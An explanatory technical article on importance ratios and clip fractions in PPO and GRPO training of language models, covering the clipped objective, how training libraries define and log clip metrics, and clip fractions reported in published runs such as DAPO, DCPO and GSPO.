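# Clip fractions and importance ratios in PPO training of language models

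## What is an importance ratio, and when does PPO clip a token?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers use to train language models after pretraining, either on human preferences or on problems whose answers software can check. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO trains a language model on text the model produced a short time earlier. The importance ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word) is the probability the model gives the token now divided by the probability it gave when it produced the text. Once the ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction training was pushing it, PPO clips the token, which removes its gradient from the update. The clip fraction is the share of tokens clipped this way, although logged clip fractions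 do not all follow that definition. Using either number to judge how tightly PPO restrains a model requires knowing exactly which tokens the rule affects.

### Sampling and updating

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to every possible action in every situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far, and the action is the next token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as $\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities over all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response.

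Training alternates between sampling and learning. The current model answers a batch of prompts, often several times each, by drawing tokens at random from its own probabilities. Each answer is called a rollout, and the version of the model that produced it is called the old policy. A reward model or an answer checker scores the rollouts. The training software then divides them into smaller groups called minibatches. For each minibatch in turn, it computes a gradient and updates the model's weights. One pass through the whole batch is an epoch. After one or more epochs, the software discards the rollouts and the updated model answers new prompts.

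*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes 16 updates per batch. Each batch has 512 prompts with 16 responses each, and the resulting 8,192 rollouts are split into minibatches of 512. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes splitting 8,192 outputs into 16 minibatches, for a 32-billion-parameter model, and training on them for a single epoch. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a lower figure of one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. Even in a single epoch, when each rollout is used only once, most of the data comes from a slightly older version of the model. By the sixteenth minibatch, the model has been updated fifteen times since it generated the rollouts.

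### The importance ratio

For a token $y_t$ in a rollout, the importance ratio is

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights. Software usually subtracts the two log-probabilities and exponentiates the result.

The name comes from importance sampling, a way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Suppose the old policy chose some token 10% of the time in a given context and the current policy would choose it 13% of the time. The batch then contains too few examples of that choice, and giving each one a weight of 1.3 makes up the shortfall. The per-token ratio corrects only for the choice of the next token, even though the current policy would also have produced different text before it. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) deliberately made the same approximation in *Trust Region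 Policy Optimization*. At the old policy, the approximate objective has the same value and gradient as the true one, so a small enough step that improves the approximation also improves the policy, but the approximation doesn't show how small the step must be.

On the first minibatch, the current and old policies are the same model, so every ratio is 1 in exact arithmetic. Numerical differences between sampling and training software can move the ratios off 1 before any update. The ratios spread out as updates accumulate. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* that when a run makes only one update per batch, the ratio stays at 1, so PPO never clips a token.

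### The advantage, and what GRPO changes

The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better or worse a token or response turned out than expected. Training should raise the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lower it if the advantage is negative. Standard PPO gets the expected value from a value model, a second network that predicts the remaining reward at each position in the text, so it can give each token its own advantage.

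*DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the value model. Such a network is typically about as large as the policy, which costs memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. The replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

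Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, every token in response $i$ has this same advantage. If a correct answer gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, as in *DAPO*, and 4 of 16 responses are correct, each token in the correct responses has an advantage of about +1.73 and each token in the wrong ones about −0.58. If all 16 responses are correct, the advantages are all zero, and the clipped objective gives no gradient for those tokens, whatever their ratios are.

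PPO for language models usually subtracts from the reward a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. GRPO puts that penalty directly into the objective. The penalty is separate from clipping, which depends on how far the model has moved since the current batch was sampled. *DeepSeek-R1* reports updating the reference model every 400 steps, and *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. GRPO uses the same clipping rule as PPO, which is why Qi and colleagues count it as a PPO variant. The runs in *DeepSeekMath* made only one update after each round of sampling, so in exact arithmetic the clip in the first GRPO objective had no effect.

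### The clipped objective and its gradient

For each token, PPO computes

$$L_t = \min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_t\big)$$

and training tries to raise the average of $L_t$. The clip function returns $r_t$ when it lies inside the interval and the nearer edge when it does not. The original algorithm had one ε for both edges, and Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2, which allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.2. *DAPO* separated the edges, keeping 0.2 below and allowing 0.28 above so that improbable tokens have more room to rise.

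The weight update uses the gradient of $L_t$, which depends on which of the two terms the minimum selects. When $A_t$ is positive, the minimum is $r_t A_t$ for every ratio up to $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, including ratios below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$. Above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, the minimum is the constant $(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_t$, which has zero gradient. When $A_t$ is negative, a larger ratio gives a smaller product, so the minimum is $r_t A_t$ for every ratio down to $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, including ratios above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. Below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, the minimum is the constant $(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})A_t$, and the gradient is again zero.

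Wherever $r_t A_t$ is the selected term, its gradient is $A_t \nabla_\theta r_t$. The old policy's probability is a fixed number, so only the numerator of the ratio varies with the weights, and $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Together these give

$$\nabla_\theta L_t = M_t \cdot A_t \cdot r_t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

with the mask $M_t$ equal to

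- 0 if $A_t > 0$ and $r_t > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$
- 0 if $A_t < 0$ and $r_t < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$
- 1 in every other case.

Zhang and colleagues derive this form with a single ε, and Qi and colleagues write the mask with two. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of weight change that makes the token more probable. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update goes along that direction or against it, and the sizes of the advantage and the ratio scale the step. The mask keeps a token's full gradient right up to the clipping edge and removes all of it just beyond.

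### Four cases, two of them clipped

A ratio can leave the range on either side and the advantage can have either sign, which makes four combinations.

| | Ratio above 1 + ε_high | Ratio below 1 − ε_low |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | No gradient (clip-high) | Full gradient, raises the probability |
| Negative advantage | Full gradient, lowers the probability | No gradient (clip-low) |

PPO therefore clips a token only when its probability has moved outside the clip range in the desired direction. If the probability has moved outside the range in the wrong direction, the gradient still applies and pushes it back. A count of all ratios outside the range would include both clipped and unclipped tokens.

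With ε = 0.2 on both sides, a token whose probability was 0.10 at sampling time and is now 0.13 has a ratio of 1.3. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Small changes to the weights don't change this value, so the token's gradient is zero. It became zero when the probability passed 0.12. *DAPO* uses a wider upper limit, which would raise that threshold to 0.128, so the token would still be clipped.

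If the same token has an advantage of −1, the unclipped term is −1.3 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient is nonzero and equals −1 × 1.3 × $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The update lowers the token's probability, with a weight of 1.3 instead of the 1 it would have had in the first minibatch. Clipping doesn't limit this weight when the advantage is negative, so a token with a ratio of 5 gets a weight of 5.

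A token with a negative advantage can become more probable because all tokens share the model's weights, so an update that raises a phrase's probability in a good response can also raise it in similar contexts in bad ones. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the gradient that corrects this. If PPO used the clipped term alone, the token at 0.13 would lose its gradient under a negative advantage as well as a positive one, and its own term would not push its probability back down. Schulman and colleagues describe the objective as ignoring a change in the ratio only when including it would improve the objective, which makes the result a pessimistic estimate, or lower bound, of the unclipped objective.

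Because tokens share weights, a clipped token's probability can also keep changing. Its own term contributes no gradient, but the terms of other tokens can move its ratio further outside the range. A single large step can also take a token from well inside the range to well outside it, since the mask depends on the ratio before the update. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* notes that the clipped version of PPO has no constraint and only removes an incentive, so the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. As a second safeguard, the accompanying code stops taking gradient steps on a batch once the average divergence between the policies passes a threshold.

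### A cheap substitute for a trust region

Clipping replaced an explicit limit on that divergence, which has two common measures. The total variation (TV) divergence is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome, and ranges from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over outcomes drawn from $p$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If the probability of the token in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.13 and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink proportionally to make up the difference, the TV divergence at that position is 0.03 and the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.004.

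Schulman and colleagues proved in 2015 that a new policy's true performance is at least the importance-weighted estimate minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the largest TV divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. As long as the policies stay close, the penalty is small, so improving the estimate is a safe way to improve the policy. Limiting the KL divergence also keeps the penalty small, because the square of the TV divergence is at most half the KL divergence. The original penalty also contains a factor that becomes infinite when future rewards count as much as immediate ones, which is the usual setting for language models. Qi and colleagues proved a version for that setting in which the penalty contains the factor $T(T-1)$, where $T$ is the maximum response length.

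The 2015 penalty, used as written, would have made the steps very small. The practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), instead maximizes the estimate subject to a limit δ on the KL divergence. In theory, the limit should hold in every situation, but this is impractical to enforce, so TRPO limits the average divergence. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines the trust region as the set of policies within the limit. The term is also used more loosely for the policies close enough to the old one that the old policy's data remains a reliable guide.

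Each TRPO update solves an optimization problem with a quadratic approximation to its constraint, and TRPO does not work with some common network designs. PPO needs only ordinary gradient steps and a few changed lines of code. The ratio it clips is still related to divergence because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the TV divergence at a position equals half the average of $|r_t - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO tests $|r_t - 1|$ only for the token that was drawn.

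The evidence for this substitute was experimental. Schulman and colleagues (2017) compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 at ε = 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1, and 0.70 at 0.3. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average fell to −0.39, which they attributed to one task where training ended far below the random starting policy. The policies in these tests were very different from a language model, which chooses among many thousands of tokens. They were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units that produced continuous motor commands.

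## How is a clip fraction measured, and what can it hide?

A clip fraction is one number of tokens divided by another, and training libraries disagree about both numbers. Some code counts every token whose ratio lies outside the clip range. Other code counts only the tokens whose gradient PPO removes. For a batch of $N$ tokens, with $M_i$ the mask from the previous section (0 for a clipped token, 1 otherwise), the two versions are

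$$f_{\text{range}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : r_i < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}} \text{ or } r_i > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\}, \qquad f_{\text{grad}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - M_i)$$

The fraction of tokens with ratios outside the clip range is never smaller than the fraction PPO clips, because it also includes tokens with zero advantage and tokens whose ratios rose above the range despite a negative advantage or fell below it despite a positive one. If ratios drifted with no relation to the advantages, PPO would clip only about half of the tokens outside the range.

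### What the libraries log

The open-source library verl logs a metric called `pg_clipfrac`, the fraction of tokens whose clipped loss is larger than their unclipped loss. PPO's clipping rule removes the gradient for exactly these tokens, so the metric is $f_{\text{grad}}$ with both edges combined.

A second metric, `pg_clipfrac_lower`, measures the share of tokens affected by "dual clipping", which verl adds to PPO. Dual clipping caps the loss of a token with a negative advantage once its ratio passes a second limit, 3 by default. Past that limit, the token gets no gradient, unlike in standard PPO. `pg_clipfrac` leaves these tokens out, so the share of tokens without a gradient is the sum of the two metrics. "Lower" does not refer to the lower edge of the clip range here, but it does in verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which covers diffusion models and uses the same name for ratios below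 1 − ε.

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, logs clipping at the lower and upper edges of the clip range separately. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page lists `clip_ratio/low_mean`, `clip_ratio/high_mean` and a combined `clip_ratio/region_mean`. The formulas there use only the ratio, but another Hugging Face description of the metrics also requires a negative advantage for a low clip and a positive one for a high clip, which makes them versions of $f_{\text{grad}}$. Despite its name, `clip_ratio/high_max` is the largest clip fraction among batches or parallel processes, not the largest ratio. According to Hugging Face, clipping has no effect at TRL's default of one pass over each set of rollouts, so a clip ratio of zero under that default is not evidence that the policy is moving slowly.

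TorchRL, a library from the PyTorch project, uses the broader count. The code in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.grpo* clamps each log-ratio to the clip range and counts every token whose log-ratio changes as a result, whatever the token's advantage. A library's documentation doesn't always make clear which count it uses. The documentation for torchtune, also from PyTorch, describes its metric as the fraction of ratios that were clipped, but the code counts only tokens that lose their gradient.

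OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* documents settings for dual clipping and for separate upper and lower clip edges, but it doesn't list the clip fraction among its training metrics, which include policy loss, KL divergence, entropy and gradient norm. Thinking Machines' *PPO*, a page on the company's Tinker training service, lists only the summed loss as a diagnostic. However, Tinker returns every token's current log-probability, so users who keep the sampling log-probabilities can compute either version of the clip fraction.

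Some metrics with "clip" in their names are unrelated to PPO's clipping rule. TRL's `completions/clipped_ratio` and the `response_length/clip_ratio` in walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary* both measure the share of responses cut off at the maximum length. A value of 10% would be unremarkable for either metric but very large for a token clip fraction.

Tokens can also lose their gradient for reasons other than PPO's clipping. OpenRLHF can compute a second ratio, between the probabilities that the training and sampling software give a token. One of its options zeroes the contribution of any token whose second ratio falls outside an interval, 0.5 to 5 by default. verl multiplies its losses by similar correction weights after computing `pg_clipfrac`. The clip fraction doesn't include tokens that these corrections remove.

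### Averages over minibatches and responses

In many runs, the old probabilities come from the training software, so the first minibatch's ratios are all 1 and nothing is clipped. If four minibatches have clip fractions of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3%, the logged average is 0.15%, half the last minibatch's fraction. The last fraction is twice the average for any number of minibatches, as long as the fraction grows in equal steps from zero. The gap is wider if clipping starts late. If only the last of 16 minibatches clips anything, its clip fraction is 16 times the logged average. Tinker divides by the sampling software's probabilities, so even its first minibatch can have ratios other than 1.

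Averaging can also change how much each token counts. Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, which proposes a clip range that varies with a token's probability, report a "token clipping ratio", the proportion of tokens that clipping excludes from the update. They compute it separately for each microbatch, a slice of data small enough to process at once, and average the results:

$$\text{TCR} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{micro}}}\sum_{m=1}^{N_{\text{micro}}} \frac{\text{clipped tokens in microbatch } m}{\text{all tokens in microbatch } m}$$

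This formula gives every microbatch equal weight, however many tokens it contains. If 8 of 8,000 tokens are clipped in one microbatch and 8 of 1,000 in another, the formula gives 0.45%, although only 0.18% of all 9,000 tokens are clipped. The SWIFT training library averages across responses instead, which gives tokens in short responses more weight.

The denominator can include tokens that could never have been clipped, such as the zero-advantage tokens in GRPO groups with identical rewards. Yang and colleagues found that over 400 training steps, only 43.8% of GRPO responses had a nonzero advantage, averaged across four models. If responses with zero and nonzero advantages are equally long, a clip fraction of 0.1% over all tokens is 0.23% of the tokens with a nonzero advantage. *DAPO* discards groups with identical rewards, so a DAPO run could log more than twice the clip fraction of a GRPO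 run even if PPO treats the remaining tokens the same way. TorchRL's denominator also includes padding, which is added to short responses to match the length of the longest one. Padding always has a ratio of 1, so it lowers the clip fraction.

In responses of 8,000 tokens, a clip fraction of 0.1% means an average of 8 clipped tokens per response. If every token had an independent 0.1% chance of being clipped, only about one such response in 3,000 would have no clipped tokens. But the clip fraction would also be 0.1% if one response in every hundred had 800 clipped tokens and the other 99 had none. When the ratio applies to a whole response instead of a token, TRL counts clipped responses, while verl counts all the tokens in them.

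### Why a share of tokens is not a share of the gradient

The size of a token's gradient depends on $|A_i|$, $r_i$ and $\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert$, which all vary between tokens. In the earlier example with 4 correct responses out of 16, clipping a token in a correct response removes three times as much gradient as clipping one in a wrong response, if everything else is equal. Tokens clipped at the upper edge have ratios above 1.2 with the usual setting, so without clipping they would have more weight than a token whose probability hadn't changed.

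The last factor varies most. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. This derivative is 0.01 for a token at 99% and 0.7 for a token at 30%. Most tokens have high probabilities. When Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter math model, about 95% of the generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after roughly 60 steps.

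A batch might contain 1,000 tokens with equally large advantages, 950 with a probability of 0.99 and 50 with a probability of 0.3. Without the ratios, the derivatives with respect to the sampled tokens' logits add up to 9.5 for the first group and 35 for the second. If PPO clips 5 tokens from the second group, the clip fraction is 0.5%, but those tokens account for 8% of the total. This is only a rough guide to the real gradient, because contributions from different tokens can cancel and the gradient also depends on the layers below the logits.

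High-probability tokens are also hard to clip at the upper edge. Yang and colleagues point out that a token whose old probability is at least 1/1.2, or about 0.83, cannot reach a ratio above 1.2, since no probability exceeds 1. They conclude that most tokens are in a region where clipping never occurs, but this holds only for the upper edge. A token whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.70 has a ratio of 0.74, and PPO clips it at the lower edge if its advantage is negative.

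Libraries can also average the loss within each response first, which gives a token in a 500-token response 16 times the weight of one in an 8,000-token response. verl offers this option, but its `pg_clipfrac` counts every token equally whichever averaging the user chooses.

### Describing the whole distribution

Both versions of the clip fraction record only whether a ratio has crossed a limit of the clipping range, so a token with a ratio just above 1.2 counts the same as one with a ratio of 20. Quantiles and the maximum show how far the ratios extend, and several averages summarize their spread.

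In an example with ten tokens, six have a ratio of 1, and the others have ratios of 1.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 2. The tokens at 0.5 and 2 both have positive advantages, and ε is 0.2 on both sides, so PPO clips the token at 2 but not the one at 0.5. The last column of the table shows an otherwise identical example in which the ratio of 2 is 20.

| Statistic | Formula | Largest ratio 2 | Largest ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
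| Share outside the range | $f_{\text{range}}$ | 20% | 20% |
| Share with gradient removed | $f_{\text{grad}}$ | 10% | 10% |
| Median ratio | middle of the sorted ratios | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean ratio | $\frac{1}{N}\sum r_i$ | 1.05 | 2.85 |
| Mean distance from 1 | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \lvert r_i - 1\rvert$ | 0.17 | 1.97 |
| Second moment of log r | $\frac{1}{N}\sum (\log r_i)^2$ | 0.098 | 0.948 |
| Effective sample size, as a share of N | $\frac{(\sum r_i)^2}{N\sum r_i^2}$ | 0.90 | 0.20 |
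| Simple KL estimate | $-\frac{1}{N}\sum \log r_i$ | 0.001 | −0.229 |
| Non-negative KL estimate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum (r_i - 1 - \log r_i)$ | 0.051 | 1.62 |

The clip fractions and the median are identical in the two cases, while every other statistic changes sharply.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends checking that the mean ratio stays around 1.0. This is a weak test because the expected ratio for tokens drawn from the old policy is $\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y) \cdot \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y) = 1$ however different the two policies are, provided the old policy gives every token some probability. A mean far from 1 can reveal a bug or a few enormous ratios, but a mean near 1 doesn't rule out a large policy change. The mean absolute difference between the ratio and 1 avoids this problem because increases and decreases both add to it.

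Effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted tokens would be as informative as the weighted ones. With the ratio of 20 in the batch, ten tokens are about as informative as two, because the token with that ratio dominates any weighted average. TorchRL computes effective sample size across the responses in a batch and logs it. Its developers note in the code that the standard formula assumes samples from the same source, whereas a training batch mixes unrelated responses, so the result is only an indication of how spread out the weights are.

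*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) uses the second moment of log r to decide which tokens to exclude from training on old data. Squaring makes every contribution non-negative and gives extreme ratios more influence. The paper proves that if all ratios lie between $1/R$ and $R$, the average of $(r-1)^2$ is at most $R^2$ times the second moment. In the first batch, this bound is 0.39 and the actual average is 0.13. In the second, the bound is 379 and the actual average is 36, so a single extreme ratio makes the bound very loose.

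### How a KL estimate can cancel

verl's `ppo_kl` is the simple estimate from the table, the average of −log r. Over tokens drawn from the old policy, its expected value is the KL divergence of the current policy from the old one. Individual terms can have either sign, however. A token whose probability has doubled contributes −0.69 and one whose probability has halved contributes +0.69, so together they add nothing. In the first batch this leaves an estimate of 0.001, even though two of the ten tokens have changed by a factor of two.

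A related defect, which Zheng and colleagues point out, is that tokens with ratios above 1 lower the KL estimate. Raising the largest ratio from 2 to 20 moves the estimate from 0.001 to −0.229, although a true KL divergence can't be negative. A limit on the estimate would therefore not restrain a token whose probability has risen sharply.

The non-negative estimate avoids the cancellation by adding $r - 1$ to each term, which leaves the expected value unchanged because the expected ratio is 1. Hugging Face gives the same formula for the penalty on drifting from the reference model, with the reference model in place of the current policy and the current policy in place of the old one. For small changes, half the average of $(\log r)^2$ is also close to the KL divergence. In the first batch it is 0.049, near the non-negative estimate of 0.051.

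Cancellation distorts the average less when there is enough data. In a batch of a million independent tokens with the same spread as the first example, the simple estimate would have a standard error of about 0.0003, which is small compared with a divergence of 0.05. But tokens within a response are not independent, and once PPO has trained on a token, its ratio is no longer a fair sample of how the policy has changed. Even an accurate average can hide a few very large ratios among a million ordinary ones. The Twinkle library logs the largest single-token KL value as well as the average, and separate clip fractions for the two edges.

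## How many tokens are clipped in practice?

Published clip fractions range from about 0.1% of tokens to more than 15%. The lowest come from algorithms that clip individual tokens and the highest from one that clips whole responses. The number of updates per batch also affects the fraction, and the choice of optimizer code can change it fourfold.

### Training from human feedback

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) reported in *Back to Basics* that PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time per batch on average. This held in all three of their setups: Pythia-6.9B trained to summarize Reddit posts, and Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They took this as a sign that training was close to "on-policy", meaning that the model being updated stayed close to the one that had written the responses.

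The clip fraction is low partly because they took two gradient steps per batch. For Pythia, a batch had 512 responses and each step used 256 of them, so on the first step every ratio was 1 and PPO had nothing to clip. If the average covers both steps, the clip fraction on the second could have been almost 10%. They also report the figure without a value for ε, and only as a bound of 5%, so the true average could be 0.2% or 4.9%.

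Ahmadian and colleagues also point to the starting model. PPO was designed for policies that begin with random weights, which a single update can badly damage. A fine-tuned language model has already concentrated its probability on a few tokens. After the first token of a response, their Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the 16 most likely, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

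To test whether clipping mattered, they trained Llama-7B on the dialogue data with clipping turned off for both the policy and the value model, whose predictions PPO code often clips in a similar way. The reward curve hardly changed. They then removed the importance ratio too, and computed advantages from the reward actually received instead of the value model's predictions. This turns PPO into the basic policy gradient, and the reward rose slightly.

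The basic policy gradient also did better than PPO when GPT-4 compared each method's answers with reference answers. On summaries, it won 70.4% of comparisons and PPO won 67.6%. On dialogue with Llama-7B, it won 52.3% and PPO won 32.0%. These win rates are weaker evidence about clipping than the reward curves, because the two methods differ in other ways and the PPO baseline may have been poor, since its Llama answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the policy gradient. The reward curves isolate clipping better, but they only show that it was unnecessary with two steps per batch, a setting where clipping has the least effect.

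*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared its own algorithm with and without PPO's clip on two models and ten benchmarks. The clipped version did worse in 14 of the 20 comparisons and better in 4. Each version had only one random seed.

The best source of exact numbers from human-feedback training is Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduced OpenAI's 2019 code for training GPT-2 to write with a particular sentiment or descriptive style. In a debugging test, the developers trained on identical prompts, responses and rewards with three versions of the Adam optimizer, set the clipping range ε to 0.2, and recorded the statistics from the first two epochs.

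| | OpenAI's original (TensorFlow Adam) | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip fraction | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the ratio | 0.0008 | 0.0054 | 0.0008 |
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

Training with PyTorch's version of Adam clipped 4.4 times as many tokens because of how it handles a small constant that Adam adds to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. PyTorch in effect shrinks this constant early in training, by a factor of about 32 on the first step with Adam's usual settings, which makes the updates larger. The effect was stronger in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, where the clip fraction and KL divergence rose much further. Two teams could therefore use the same data, learning rate and ε and still log very different clip fractions.

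The table also shows the shape of the ratio distribution, which is rarely reported. In OpenAI's original code, the standard deviation of the ratio was about 0.028, so the clipping thresholds were about seven standard deviations from 1. A normal distribution would put almost no tokens that far out, yet PPO clipped one in 220. Most ratios were very close to 1 and a small minority were much further away, but even those stayed between 0.74 and 1.23.

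Beyond these two sources, there is little evidence about clipping in training from human feedback. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) looked for statistics that show when PPO training is going wrong, and recommended perplexity (how surprising the model finds its own text), response length, and KL divergence from the reference model. It didn't include the clip fraction, although clipping was possible because those runs sampled 128 responses at a time and trained on 32.

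*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarization, made four passes over each batch of 512 responses, with ε at 0.2 and a learning rate three times that of Ahmadian and colleagues. A bound measured over two steps at the lower learning rate is weak evidence of how many tokens PPO clips in this setup. The paper also recommends turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, because otherwise the ratios differ from 1 even before the first update.

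### Trends in reasoning training

Reasoning runs often make more updates per batch. In *DCPO*, Yang and colleagues compared training methods on four Qwen2.5 models, using about 25,000 math problems. Each run lasted 400 steps and split each generation batch of 512 into minibatches of 32, which gave 16 updates per batch. The clip range was 0.8 to 1.2 for GRPO and 0.8 to 1.28 for DAPO.

Under GRPO, the clip fraction rose over training in the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter models and fell in the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models. Under DAPO, it rose in all four. With both algorithms, the clip fraction also fluctuated widely and occasionally spiked, which an average over the whole run would hide.

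One reason for the difference between the algorithms could be that zero-advantage tokens count toward GRPO's clip fraction but not DAPO's. The share of GRPO responses with a nonzero advantage fell from above 90% early in training to below 50%, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it reached 30% after about 200 steps. A fall from 90% to 30% would cut the clip fraction by two-thirds even if tokens with a nonzero advantage were still clipped at the same rate. But the share fell under GRPO in every model, including the two where the clip fraction rose, so something else must have outweighed this effect in those two.

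Growing certainty could also affect clip fractions, since high-probability tokens can't reach the upper edge of the clip range. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply under GRPO, while DAPO kept it much higher in the three larger models. This fits the clip fractions of the larger models, which fell under GRPO and rose under DAPO, but not those of the smallest model, where entropy fell and the clip fraction rose under both algorithms.

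These results are not enough to establish a general relationship with model size, because the models also differed in their earlier training. The smallest was a math model tuned to follow instructions, the 7-billion-parameter one was a math model without that tuning, and the other two were general-purpose base models. Any of these differences could matter as much as the number of parameters.

DCPO itself clipped about a tenth as many tokens as GRPO or DAPO, and its clip fraction stayed nearly constant. Its range depends on $q$, the token's probability under the old policy. The upper edge is

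$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \frac{4\varepsilon_{\text{high}}}{q}}$$

with $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.2$ and a cap of 10. For a token with an old probability of 1%, this gives 5, so the token can rise to 5% before losing its gradient. GRPO would clip it at 1.2%. The lower edge drops to 0.5 for tokens with an old probability of 64% or less, but both edges stay close to GRPO's for tokens that were nearly certain. The tenfold drop therefore points to unlikely and moderately likely tokens as the source of most of GRPO's clipping.

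### A hundredfold gap between GRPO and GSPO

The largest reported difference comes from changing what the algorithm clips. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO, which Alibaba's Qwen team used to train its Qwen3 models. GSPO gives each response $y$ a single ratio:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log r_t\right)$$

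Here $x$ is the prompt and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If it is above the clip range when the advantage is positive, or below the range when the advantage is negative, the whole response contributes no gradient.

The comparison used a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Each batch was split into four minibatches. The clip range was 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO, a range that Zheng and colleagues say they tuned carefully, and 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO. Averaged over training, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. The blog post *GSPO vs GRPO* gives the averages as about 0.13% for GRPO and 15% for GSPO. If the first of the four minibatches clips nothing, the averages over the other three are about 0.17% and 20%.

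Part of the gap between GSPO's and GRPO's clip fractions comes from how clipped tokens are counted. When GSPO clips a response of 8,000 tokens, all 8,000 count as clipped, including those whose probabilities haven't changed. At its clip fraction of 0.13%, GRPO would clip an average of about ten tokens in a response of that length.

The rest comes from the ratio and its much narrower range. Because GSPO averages the log-ratios, the total change it permits grows in proportion to the length of the response:

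| Response length | Total log-probability change at the lower edge | Response probability multiplied by | Total log-probability change at the upper edge | Response probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | −0.15 | 0.86 | +0.20 | 1.22 |
| 3,000 tokens | −0.90 | 0.41 | +1.20 | 3.3 |
| 8,000 tokens | −2.40 | 0.09 | +3.20 | 24.5 |

An 8,000-token response can become 11 times less likely before it reaches the lower edge of GSPO's range. That is an average fall in probability of only 0.03% per token, whereas GRPO lets each token's probability fall by 20%.

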